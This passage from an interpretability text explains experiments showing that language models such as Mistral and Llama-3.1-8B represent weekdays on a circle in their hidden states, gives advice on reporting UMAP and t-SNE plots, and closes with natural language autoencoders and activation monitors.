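In one experiment, researchers took the hidden state at the day's name, at a chosen layer, and reduced it to its top five principal components. Within these, they fitted a plane on which the seven days lie on a circle. They then moved the state to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. If the plane contains the information the model uses to answer, changing Monday to Friday when the prompt asks for the day two days later should change the answer from Wednesday to Sunday.

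In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire hidden state with one from a prompt about the other day of the week. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues also moved the state to other points on the plane of the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

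They repeated the test in Mistral with the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found, and measured the original answer's logit minus the new answer's. At layer 8, the average difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted to that layer. Both are negative, so the new answer had the higher logit on average. At layer 6, the sparse autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, but the circle fitted at layer 8 gave 0.03. A plane that works only at the layer where it was fitted may partly reflect quirks of the sample used to fit it.

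### What the weekday ring means

The interventions support the claim that these models get the day from the ring. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's hidden state towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the ring represented continuous time. Two later studies tested stronger interpretations.

Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. The researchers then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the hidden state halfway to the next day on the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same length along a direction outside the ring, taken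 from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. A change of the same length in a random direction had almost no effect.

The random direction is an important control because any large enough change can disrupt a model. An effect is informative only if other changes of the same size don't produce it.

Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't produce states in the gaps between days either. The state moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed close to one day's direction. Small changes to the hidden state had the least effect near the seven days and more between them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They acknowledge that researchers don't fully understand why some regions are less sensitive, and that weekdays, which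 are discrete, may be a special case.

Moving the state around the ring changed the output in steps at layer 2 but smoothly at layer 28. Layer 28 is close to the output, where small changes to the state affect the logits fairly directly, so a smooth response there is weak evidence that the ring itself is continuous.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B arrives at the answer by ordinary addition. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does not use the more obvious method of rotating the starting month around the circle by the required number of steps.

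The main evidence comes from copying part of the hidden state between prompts at layer 18. A state from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with February, and a state from "six months after August" made it complete an addition with 14, or sometimes 114. More than 60% of the copies from month questions gave the predicted sum, and none gave a month. At the last token, where the model combines the two inputs, the circle for the answer reliably appeared only by layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

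Feucht and colleagues traced much of the calculation to 28 of the layer's MLP neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other MLP neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%.

This doesn't contradict the earlier interventions. Moving a state around the circle changes the starting day or month in the model's calculation, so the answer changes whatever method the model uses. Engels and colleagues showed that the circle provides an input to the calculation. Feucht and colleagues' experiments suggest that the model doesn't calculate the answer by rotating around the circle, at least in Llama-3.1-8B and for questions that count forwards.

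### What to report with a figure

De Bodt and colleagues give 20 recommendations for making and presenting layouts, several of which matter particularly for plots of tokens. Colouring the same layout by other known properties can reveal an unwanted cause of a cluster. In the weekday example, these properties would include the word's frequency, its position, the source of the text and whether the token starts with a space. When there are thousands of points, the software should draw them in random order so that the last group drawn doesn't hide the others. Both axes need the same scale. t-SNE and UMAP plots should have no tick marks, which suggest that readers can measure distances.

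Colours can also mislead if they come from the layout, because they always look well separated in it. De Bodt and colleagues coloured their Wikipedia plot by clusters that an algorithm found in the two-dimensional UMAP layout, and they warn readers not to use those clusters for further analysis.

A caption or methods section for the weekday plot should let someone else reproduce it. It might include:

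- **Vectors:** GPT-2 small, residual stream at the end of block 7, last token of each text
- **Text:** 7,000 web excerpts of 16 tokens, 100 for each of 70 words, from different documents than the exploratory plot
- **Preparation:** scaled to unit length, no centring, no tokens removed
- **Projection:** UMAP with the software version, distance measure, *n_neighbors*, *min_dist* and random seed
- **Quality:** share of the ten nearest neighbours preserved
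- **Test:** label agreement in the full space for each class, beside the result for shuffled labels

De Bodt and colleagues also ask researchers to disclose how they explored the data. A researcher who chose one plot after looking at twelve layers with five settings each should say so, because the most striking of 60 plots is weaker evidence than a single planned one. The other layouts can go in a supplement. For an intervention, researchers should also report the layer, the size of the change and the effect of a random change of the same size.

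### Translating hidden states into text

Newer tools describe a hidden state in words instead of plotting it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a hidden state into a written description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the hidden state from the description alone. A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse.

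Such a tool could suggest what the points in an unexplained cluster have in common, but its answer would be another hypothesis to test. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.
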